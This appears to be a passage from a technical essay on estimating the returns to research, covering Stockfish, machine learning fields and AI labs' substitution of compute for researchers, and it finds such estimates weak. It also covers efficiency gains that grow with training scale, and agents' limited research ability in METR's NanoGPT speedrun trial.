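Bloom and colleagues used a variant that estimates β directly. They assumed a value for λ, measured how far research productivity had fallen between two periods, and divided the fall by the rise in the technology, both in logarithms. If productivity halves while the technology triples, β is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63. For the American economy, the approximation adds an error of only a few percent, but Erdil and colleagues advise against it because the exact solution can be used instead and avoids the error.

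### Linear regression and the problem of parallel trends

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the research equation into a linear one:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Standard regression can then estimate all three constants, with standard errors, but it needs a series of measurements of A and I at short intervals. It fails if A ever stays flat or falls, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. This ruled the method out for American productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983. Longer intervals would hide such declines, but the regression assumes that effort is roughly constant within each interval, which is less true of longer intervals.

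A more serious problem affects every method. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, as in the earlier example, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, however many years they cover.

To separate the two constants, we need departures from the trend. If effort jumps in a year when the technology is on its usual path, the response of growth shows λ. If the technology jumps while effort stays on its path, the change in growth afterwards shows β. The correlation ρ between ln A and ln I measures how rare such departures are. A share ρ² of the variation in one series is predictable from the other, and only the remaining 1 − ρ² helps to tell their effects apart. The regression's standard errors for β and λ are thus as large as they would be with uncorrelated series and a smaller sample of

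effective observations = n × (1 − ρ²)

Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole economy run from 1948 to 2014, which gives 66 yearly steps. The correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is about 0.974, so the 66 observations carry only as much information as 66 × (1 − 0.974²), or about 3, would if the two were uncorrelated. That is no more than the number of constants to estimate. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 13 observations, and with 0.5, about 50.

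The machine learning data cover a much shorter period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed language models from 2012 to 2023. If efficiency and effort were as closely correlated in these data as in the American data, eleven yearly steps would give about as much information as half an observation. More frequent measurements would help only if they recorded departures from the trend that yearly figures miss.

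### Maximum likelihood

Progress is uneven, and sometimes a measured technology gets worse. Maximum likelihood deals with this by adding randomness to the research equation and choosing the constants that make the observed series most probable. It needs a long series and a mathematical description of the randomness. It can handle declines and sudden jumps, and it makes the best use of the data if the description is right.

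The exact solution suggests how to add randomness to the model. Effort acts like the speed of a clock, so a field with twice the I^λ does two days' worth of research in one day, and random gains and losses can accumulate on the same clock. One still has to decide whether each unit of research effort has its own luck, which would largely cancel out in a big field, or everyone working on a given day shares the same luck, which would not. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the estimates of β, λ and r, although theory gives little reason to prefer either option. A wrong description of the noise can bias the estimates however long the series is, so they sometimes prefer the cruder regression.

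They fitted the equation to the American data by maximum likelihood, measuring effort by the number of researchers. They estimated β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82). Their r was 0.245, close to the 0.27 they got by dividing a growth rate of 1.41% a year by one of 5.15%.

To measure the uncertainty in r, they refitted the model to 100 artificial versions of the data (bootstrapping). The standard error was 17.4, seventy times the estimate, because r is a ratio and becomes very large when β is near zero. In six of the 100 refits λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without these six, the median r was 0.251 and the standard error was only 0.056. The data therefore determine r quite well, but only if we assume that research effort speeds up progress.

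Using the data alone, Erdil and colleagues could not reject λ = 0, the case in which effort has no influence. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if λ were 0, chance would favour a nonzero λ at least this strongly 13% of the time. Six of the 100 results were negative, which suggests a p-value of 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

This result weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. The claim is based on the fact that effort grew by 5.15% a year without speeding up growth, which implies that each unit of effort became less effective. If λ is zero, effort has no effect on growth, so the growing number of researchers is no evidence that research became harder. The only remaining evidence for a positive β would be the modest slowdown in productivity growth. Erdil and colleagues think their result supports earlier criticism by Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who argued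 that Bloom and colleagues' findings, especially on Moore's Law, do not hold under reasonable changes in the measure of effort.

The test does not show that λ is zero, though. The best estimate was 1.33, and a test with so little independent information would often miss a real effect. There are also good reasons from outside the data to think that researchers cause some technological progress. Someone who accepts them can still conclude that β is well above zero, but that conclusion depends on those reasons as much as on the data.

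### A chess program with good data

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that its developers have improved in small steps for over a decade. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its strength and a daily record of the research behind it, far more data than they had for any other software they studied.

The chess program's developers measure its strength in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. Erdil and colleagues converted these ratings into efficiency using the fact that a chess program plays better when it has more time to think. They assumed that a gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by e^(ΔE/143). A new version rated 99 points above the old one is then twice as efficient, because the old one would need about twice as much time to play as well.

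They measured effort as the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing system, averaged over 30 days. When somebody proposes a change to the program, Fishtest plays games with and without it to see whether it helps. The count measures activity directly, but it depends on computing power as well as ideas, so more machines could raise it without anyone having more ideas. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 16, Fishtest can run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

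In August 2020 the Stockfish developers replaced many of the program's expert-written rules for judging positions with a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games, which the formula converts into a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the difference between versions 11 and 12 at about 130 points, which converts to a 2.5-fold gain. At the program's average pace of 55% a year, a 1.9-fold gain takes nearly a year and a half.

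The method came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so Fishtest had recorded none of the work that went into inventing it. Erdil and colleagues allowed for such jumps by using a noise model that occasionally produces large upward ones. With bell-curve noise, a single jump could have biased the estimates of β and λ.

The table compares the results with those for the American economy. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

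| | American economy | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 66 | 255 |
| β | 5.42 ± 2.51 | 0.476 ± 0.066 |
| λ | 1.33 ± 0.82 | 0.392 ± 0.079 |
| r | 0.251 ± 0.056 (if λ > 0) | 0.825 ± 0.15 |
| r from dividing growth rates | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| p-value for λ = 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

For Stockfish, the estimates of β and λ both have small errors because the number of tests rose and fell in ways that the program's strength did not follow closely. Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only about 31%, and doubling efficiency slows it by about 28%, which means ideas for improving Stockfish have become harder to find.

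The evidence that testing matters at all is statistically significant but not overwhelming. Erdil and colleagues fitted one model with λ free and another with λ fixed at zero to the first 80% of the data, then used both to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times more probable under the model with λ free. They chose the 80% cutoff so that the jump of 2020 fell in the first part, because with an earlier cutoff the comparison would have depended on which model allowed for larger surprises.

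Faster progress could also cause more testing. Contributors may run more tests when the program is improving quickly and new ideas look promising, which would make the estimate of λ too high. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only through the amount of testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable and found none.

Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives a naive r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. If the fitted value is right, testing that grows by 23% a year would in the long run support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In that case, the program has been like the young field in the first example, and its progress will slow down unless testing grows faster.

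### How much the chess result depends on the conversion

The standard error of 0.15 covers only the randomness in the data, not the conversion from ratings to efficiency, which is at least as uncertain. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's documentation, reports that a 1% speed-up is worth 1.43 points in games of one minute a side and 2.10 points in games of ten seconds a side. The figure of 143 matches the one-minute measurement. Using the ten-second rate instead would shrink the logarithms of all the efficiency gains by about a third, and r by the same proportion, to about 0.56.

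The project also recommends these rates only for speed-ups of up to about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues applied theirs to gains many times that size. In one set of one-minute games, version 17 was 164 points stronger than version 14, which the formula converts into a 3.1-fold gain. But version 14 needed about 16 times as much thinking time to match version 17, according to *Useful data*. If the formula had understated progress by this much throughout, the true r would be about 2.4 times as high, or roughly 2.

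The exchange rate between thinking time and rating points has also changed. In games of five seconds a side, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 points for version 7 and about 25 for version 15, so a point gained recently represents a larger efficiency gain than one gained years ago. Using a fixed rate makes progress appear to slow faster than it did and pushes β up. The best-measured case in software gives an r of about 0.6 to 2, depending on how one converts chess ratings into computing time.

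### Bayesian inference from one observation

For most software, researchers know only how much efficiency improved on average over some years. Regression and maximum likelihood can't give useful estimates of the equation's constants from so little data. Bayesian inference still can, because it starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes one's beliefs about the constants before seeing the data. It then gives more weight to combinations of constants that make the observed improvement more probable. This produces a range of plausible values for each constant, even with fewer observations than constants.

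Erdil and colleagues deliberately chose vague priors. The priors for β and λ each had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. The implied prior for r was even vaguer, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. They then updated on one observation for each of four fields, the average growth rate of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of authors who published on the subject.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Median r (90% interval) | r from dividing growth rates |
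|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |

The efficiency figure for vision comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image-labelling models. The figure for SAT solvers is less solid because Erdil and colleagues inferred it by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law with a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. If algorithms contributed more than hardware, r would be higher.

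All four medians are above 1, the threshold that matters for AI systems doing their own research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes these results, describes the excess as not statistically significant in any of the four fields. The interval for SAT solvers does lie wholly above 1, but it depends on the inferred doubling time. Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish, where r came out slightly below 1, because the Stockfish data are the best. It considers an r above 1 in software very plausible but does not regard the evidence as strong.

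### What the priors contribute

The data seem to narrow r a great deal. The top of the 90% interval is about 1,400 times the bottom in the prior, but only three times for vision. A single growth rate by itself is compatible with almost any r, since a field can improve quickly either because its returns are high or because it is young and θ is large.

Most of the narrowing comes from another part of the prior. Erdil and colleagues set the time scale of their model so that steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency was the typical outcome under the prior. This pulls the estimates towards the ratio of the growth rates. For vision, the estimate and the ratio differ by only 0.01. They acknowledge that the choice of time scale matters a lot. In effect, the Bayesian estimates for machine learning are the naive estimates with a margin of error added.

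The naive method overstated r for Stockfish by a factor of 2.9. If it did the same for vision, the true value would be about 0.5. Deep learning was a new approach in 2012, when the vision data begin, so there may have been an early burst of easy progress. Erdil and colleagues' narrow count of authors, which grew by about 90% a year, may have caused an error in the opposite direction. With a broader count that grew by 40%, dividing the growth rates would give an r of about 2.7. Both values fall outside the 90% interval, which assumes that the model and the measure of effort are right. With one observation per field, nobody can check either assumption against the data.

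The estimates of β for machine learning contain even less information. For vision, the median is 0.985, almost exactly the prior's median of 1, and the 90% interval runs from 0.22 to 4.05. For reinforcement learning, the median is 1.02 and the interval is nearly the same. The prior allowed only positive values of β, so the method could not have shown that ideas in machine learning are staying equally easy to find or getting easier. Of the software Erdil and colleagues studied, only Stockfish provides evidence for a positive β that doesn't come from the prior.

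The evidence on machine learning itself is also limited. It consists of two average growth rates, one for image-labelling models and one for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rate covers only four years and is based on how much practice a program needs to learn a task, not how much compute. Neither rate covers language models, which most researchers at the leading companies now work on.

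## Separating researchers from the compute they experiment with

The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning measured research effort by counting authors, which attributes to researchers any progress that came from their growing experimental compute. Progress per researcher can therefore hold steady while research productivity falls.

If 100 researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage every year while their experimental compute triples annually, efficiency growth per researcher stays constant. But if each 1% increase in compute adds 0.4% to research effort, their total effort grows by a factor of 3^0.4, or 1.55, each year, so efficiency growth per unit of effort falls by 36% a year. If it adds 0.67%, the fall is 52% a year.

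The number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together, so the totals alone don't show that percentage. Spending shares give it only over short periods, because over several years the shares may change, depending on how easily compute can replace researchers.

### Replaceable, proportional or bottlenecked

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

I = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

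K is experimental compute and L is research labour, both measured relative to a starting year, so each begins at 1. The weight a is compute's share of spending in that year. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a laboratory that minimizes costs raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers.

If σ is above 1, the two inputs can replace each other. A laboratory short of chips can have its staff choose experiments more carefully, and one short of staff can run more experiments with less thought about each. If σ is 1, the function reduces to K^a L^(1−a), and 1% more labour adds the same percentage to effort however much compute there is. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits effort. If σ is 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and effort equals the smaller of K and L.

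The table shows research effort when a laboratory hires more researchers and keeps its compute fixed, with two-thirds of the initial spending on compute.

| Researchers | Replaceable (σ = 2.58) | Proportional (σ = 1) | Bottleneck (σ = 0.7) | Strict bottleneck (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1 |
| 10× | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 1,000× | 174 | 10 | 2.4 | 1 |

Doubling the researchers gives almost the same result for any σ from 0.7 to 2.58, so it is hard to estimate σ from data in which the mix of inputs changes only a little. The results differ enormously only after a thousandfold increase in researchers. With σ at 0.7, adding researchers could never raise effort above about 2.6 times its initial level.

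The figure of 0.7 comes from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval measured how easily factories swap workers for capital. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI cited it as an example from another sector because it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

The value of σ also affects estimates of how much research productivity has changed in the past. If a laboratory's staff grows 1.4× a year and its experimental compute grows 3.3× a year, then over four years staff multiplies by 3.8 and compute by 119. Research effort multiplies by 67 if σ is 2.58, by 38 if it is 1, by 21 if it is 0.7 and by 3.8 if it is 0. If efficiency improved at a constant rate throughout, research productivity fell by 74% in the strict-bottleneck case (σ = 0) and by 98.5% in the case where staff and compute can readily replace each other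 (σ = 2.58).

### Comparing teams within the same year

Separating the effects of researchers and compute requires cases in which the two did not change together. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) finds such cases by comparing papers published in the same year. Those papers could all draw on the same earlier work, so differences in their results should reflect differences in people and compute.

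They studied models from 2012 to 2021 on two vision tasks, labelling images and locating objects within them. They measured output as each paper's improvement, in log-odds, over the typical model that papers of the time used as a baseline, and compute as the estimated amount each published model had used. The quality of the research team was harder to measure, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to compress the authors' track records into a single number that predicts citations and the standing of the journal. They then estimated how strongly output responded to each input.

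| Task | Papers | Exponent on compute | Exponent on the team | Compute's implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling | 96 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 29% to 31% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 41% to 44% |
| Both together | 136 | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.28 to 0.30 | 34% to 37% |

The last column shows the share of its budget that a cost-minimizing laboratory would spend on compute. In most American science and engineering, equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of the budget. Vision research with neural networks therefore depended much more on capital than ordinary research does, though it still depended more on people than on machines.

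The sum of the two exponents corresponds to λ in the research equation. For both tasks together it is 0.42 to 0.47, so a team with twice its rivals' talent and compute advances 34% to 39% further. The field as a whole would probably gain less if every team doubled its inputs at once, because teams would also duplicate each other's work.

Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated σ, by adding a term for how lopsided each team's mix of people and compute was. The estimates clustered tightly around 1, and those for the tasks with the most data were slightly above it. However, their method uses an approximation of the production function that becomes less reliable as σ moves away from 1.

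The compute exponent has a more basic problem. It partly reflects the return to scale rather than to experimenting, because a larger final training run makes a model more accurate even if its inventors had no new idea. The team exponent depends on an arbitrary choice of how to measure talent. Squaring that measure would halve the exponent on the same data and raise compute's share for both tasks together from 34% to 51%.

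The shares also differ from those in the accounts of today's language-model companies, which spend roughly 59% to 75% of their research budgets on compute. Language models may need more compute than vision did, or σ may be above 1, in which case falling compute prices would raise compute's share. At σ = 1, the share would stay the same at any price.

### What the laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu looked for σ in exactly that response to prices. Cost minimization implies that

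ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If compute per researcher rises by more, in percentage terms, than the relative price of compute falls, σ is above 1. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the longest series starting in 2014, and allowed each company its own constant. Their estimate was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked highly replaceable.

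They then considered that experiments may have to grow with the models, because a trick that works on a small model might fail on a large one. So they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which is its research compute divided by the training compute of its leading models, times a constant for how well results from smaller runs carry over. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which compute is a strict bottleneck.

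The same purchases can support both answers. In a simplified case, wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and a laboratory responds by buying four times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has doubled twice for one halving of its price, so σ is 2 when measured in compute. Over the same period, the laboratory's best model has also come to need four times as much compute. Each researcher can therefore run the same number of frontier-sized experiments as before, although each experiment costs twice as much (half the price per operation, four times the operations). The number of experiments per researcher did not change when their price doubled, so σ is 0 when measured in frontier-sized experiments.

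Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Variant | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
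| Local wages in place of company wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true for frontier experiments, but changing how compute prices were calculated moved the raw-compute estimate from far above 1, where inputs can replace each other, to slightly below 1, where one can become a bottleneck. This is a serious weakness because the price series is partly guesswork.

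The stable column depends on their assumption that research compute was a fixed fraction of training compute, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Both estimates also rely on a steady fall in compute prices at a time when laboratories were buying more compute for reasons other than price, such as new investment and the success of larger models.

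Whitfill and Wu make a case for each version. The raw-compute version has better data. But adding the size of the leading models to the equation changed σ, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

Whether research productivity fell at all depends on how compute is measured. If raw compute is the right input and σ is 2.58, the laboratory in the four-year example increased its effort 67-fold and its productivity fell sharply. If frontier experiments are the right input, σ is 0, and the number of those experiments did not grow, then the laboratory's effort did not grow either, however many people it hired, and steady progress would mean constant research productivity.

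### How large experiments have to be

Records of actual experiments provide evidence for choosing between the two versions. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used by the experiments in the original paper. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, for instance, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

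Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the compute used grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×), while the compute used in training runs grew about 4× a year. On a log scale, experiments grew roughly two-thirds as fast as the models they were meant to improve. The raw-compute version assumes the necessary size of an experiment does not grow with the models, and the frontier version assumes it grows in full proportion. On these figures, the truth lies between the two, somewhat closer to the frontier version.

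The growth also suggests falling returns to money spent on experiments. Computation per dollar improved about 1.3× a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. But the innovations may not have needed this much, since researchers with more chips may just have run larger tests. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, or on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter used negligible computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

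His totals leave out failed experiments, later checks at larger scale and everything companies kept secret. The missing trials could easily add up to more than the published ones. If laboratories' unpublished checks grew along with their models, the published figures understate how fast the compute needed has risen.

### Asking researchers, or randomizing their compute

Another approach is to ask the people who use the compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed, partly from answers to poll questions, that people working on AI capabilities would progress about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If σ is 1, this makes compute's exponent log₁₀ 2.5, or about 0.4, and labour's 0.6. A threefold slowdown would make them 0.48 and 0.52. His figure for compute is close to the estimates from vision research and well below compute's share of spending.

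One question of this kind is not enough to determine σ, because different combinations of σ and the weight on compute give the same answer. A second question about having more compute would distinguish between these combinations. The table assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort and that everyone agrees on the 2.5-fold slowdown.

| σ | Weight on compute | Pace with a tenth of the compute | Pace with ten times the compute |
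|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.4× | 1.6× |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.4× | 2.5× |
| 2.58 | 0.57 | 0.4× | 5.2× |

Managers who divide compute among teams would be good to ask, since they see which projects stall for lack of it. Cunningham and colleagues list quantities that AI companies could easily measure and share. Still, answers about a hypothetical laboratory are opinions, and researchers' reports of how much AI tools speed them up have already proved unreliable.

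Experiments would give better evidence. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Randomization matters because laboratories normally give the most compute to their best people and most promising projects, which makes compute look more productive than it is. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials to estimate σ directly.

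The teams' compute budgets would have to differ a great deal. With an exponent of 0.4, a team with twice the compute should produce 32% more. If output typically varies between equally equipped teams by a factor of 2.7, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 200 teams in each group, which is more than most laboratories could assign at random. With a tenfold difference in compute, about 19 teams in each group would be enough. If teams shared their findings, the groups would be harder to compare, and a trial inside one company wouldn't measure what happens when a whole field gets more compute. Ho and Whitfill add that testing ideas at the scale of the largest models takes a budget that few organisations have.

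### Progress on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest to a natural experiment. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two by improving the training method. Because the hardware and the target never change, a faster time reflects a better method.

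METR (2026) estimated how much work these improvements took. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours. METR then raised those estimates to match the contributors' memories and arrived at 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

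The speedrun doesn't limit how much compute people use to try out ideas, but the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If their 25 records took 24 hours of work each, the average for the six they described, their time was worth about $90,000 and compute made up about 7% of the combined cost. The speedrun therefore isolates human effort unusually well, but this also makes it very different from a laboratory that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute.

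METR found no sign of declining productivity in the recent records. From January 2025 the record time fell from about three minutes to one and a half, and each 1% gain in speed kept taking about the same amount of work. In the research equation, the work per 1% rises in proportion to A^β. That work stayed about the same while speed doubled, so β is close to 0.

This is weak evidence, as METR says. With a β of 0.5, the work per 1% would have risen by only 41%, and the estimates of hours are too rough to rule that out. One contributor reported spending 40 hours on a record for which the AI model had estimated 7. METR doubts that β would stay near 0 over a wider range.

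Before January 2025, a 1% improvement cost much less, only about $200, mostly because volunteers were importing techniques that other people had already invented. A fit to the whole series would show research productivity falling more than twelvefold, but mainly because volunteers had used up these existing techniques, whose inventors' work isn't counted. METR's comparison of records supports this explanation, since an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one.

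### When agents do the searching

METR also used the speedrun to compare AI agents with human researchers, using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. An agent achieves more than a human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Starting from a March 2026 record, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to cover their running costs and the chips for experiments.

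GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The two newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had horizons of about $2,300 and $3,300, with final improvements of 1% and 1.5%, respectively. These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 shrinks to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon grows to $14,400.

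Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its own set-up, which gave the agents 32 chips to use continuously, but doubts that a more economical set-up would have raised the maximum improvement. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly adjustments to existing settings. Plentiful compute did not make up for a shortage of good ideas, as one would expect if ideas were the bottleneck.

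Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent works faster but can reach only those below a height h. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples left is

h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

where r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Let the agent reach a fifth of the tree and work ten times as fast per dollar, with r_H = 1. On a budget of 0.1, the agent picks 13% of the apples and a person 10%. On a budget of 0.3, the agent picks 19% and a person 26%. On a budget of 1, a person picks 63%, but the agent is stuck at 20%. The expenditure horizon in this example is about 0.18, and a second agent of the same kind would add almost nothing.

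Cunningham and Shetty describe a similar result from a trial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent with a single chip tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training recipe in two days and kept about 20, for a gain of 11%. Karpathy considered the changes real but not groundbreaking.

In the model, people remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar before and after the agents' turn, so each new generation of agents produces a jump in the level of technology, followed by a return to the old pace. If we measured research effort by adding the agents' budget to the human one, measured productivity would rise sharply at each release and then fall towards zero as the agents ran out of apples they could reach. An estimate of β from that series would reflect the agents' limits, even though the apples had become no harder for people to pick. The research equation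 can't represent this because it sums up all past progress in one number, A, while in the model it matters which apples have been picked.

The model leaves out scarce experimental compute, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, and it assumes that the human rate is constant. But it does show a weakness in weighting agents by what a laboratory spends on them. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so a laboratory may spend little on them even when they are very valuable. Their share of spending would then understate how much they add to research effort, and research productivity would look higher than it is.

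## Efficiency gains that grow with the size of training runs

Growing compute can make researchers look more productive than they are, for two reasons. More experimental compute lets them test more ideas, and more training compute can make their old ideas more valuable. An improvement invented years ago may reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in a big training run than in a small one. If so, measured algorithmic efficiency rises as developers train larger models, even if nobody has a new idea.

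On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, many improvements shift the curve to the left by the same distance everywhere, so a method that halves the compute a small model needs also halves it for a large one. Other improvements make the curve steeper. Suppose a new design saves a factor of 2 in a run of 100 units, and the saving doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. In a run of a million units, the same design saves a factor of 8. An analyst who compares the dates of the two runs will record a fourfold gain in efficiency and credit it to research done in between.

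### Putting old parts back

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, investigates which inventions produced the gains. It starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which it puts at 22,000× for 2012 to 2023. The team took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

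| Newer component | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Function applied inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05× |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67× |

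The gains are small, and together they save less than the product of their separate savings. Separate tests of four of the changes implied a combined saving of 3.55×, but undoing all four at once multiplied the compute needed by only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. They also found that papers introducing an idea report much larger gains than later papers that test it. Combining published improvements therefore overstates what researchers have achieved.

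They also compared the modern transformer with the LSTM, which dominated language modelling before 2017 and reads text one word at a time, carrying a memory forward. At this small scale the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Other studies suggested that innovations the team had not tested could contribute up to another factor of ten. Even with these, the gains fell short of the 22,000× by a factor of several hundred.

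### The transformer's growing lead

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The advantage thus grew about 4.1-fold while compute grew 30-fold. If it follows a power law, the exponent is

ln(26/6.3) / ln 30 ≈ 0.42

Extending the line to 10^23 FLOP, 3.3 million times the compute of the second measurement, multiplies the advantage by about 530, to roughly 14,000×. The paper's own total of 21,400× is for 2 × 10^23 FLOP and includes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word.

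For both transformers and LSTMs, the avoidable part of the loss (what remains after subtracting the unpredictability of the text itself) shrinks as a power of compute. The revised version of the paper gives exponents of −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute reduces the avoidable loss by 19% and 14%, respectively. Because of this small difference in exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39.

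The revised version also corrects the measured advantages to 7.9× and 29×, and adds that the advantage was about 77× at the compute typical of notable models in 2017. The transformer's advantage thus depends on the scale of training.

### Why two changes dominate

The other large gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most additional compute for larger models. Under their rule, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the number of parameters by 155 and the amount of text by only 6.5. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow by about the same factor.

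The table shows how much three improvements save at different scales. The second and third columns of savings are calculated from the formulas in the revised paper.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rotary encoding | 2017-style transformer instead of LSTM | Chinchilla rule instead of Kaplan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4× | 14× | 2.6× |
| 10^18 | 1.4× | 60× | 1.1× |
| 10^20 | 1.4× | 280× | 1.2× |
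| 10^22 | 1.4× | 1,300× | 3.4× |

Kaplan's rule wasted little compute in runs of around 10^18 FLOP and wasted a lot only in much larger runs. The 1,300× assumes that the transformer follows the Chinchilla rule, so the second figure in the last row already includes the third.

Improvements that steepen the curve raise efficiency by a larger factor as training compute grows, while others raise it by the same factor at every scale. At the compute typical of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues now estimate a total gain of 3,360× since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers under Kaplan's rule accounts for 352× and the Chinchilla rule for 3.7×. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

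The total works out to about 2.1× a year. At small scale, the total is 75.8× over the same eleven years, or 1.5× a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote the paper's two rates as 2.5× and 1.5×.

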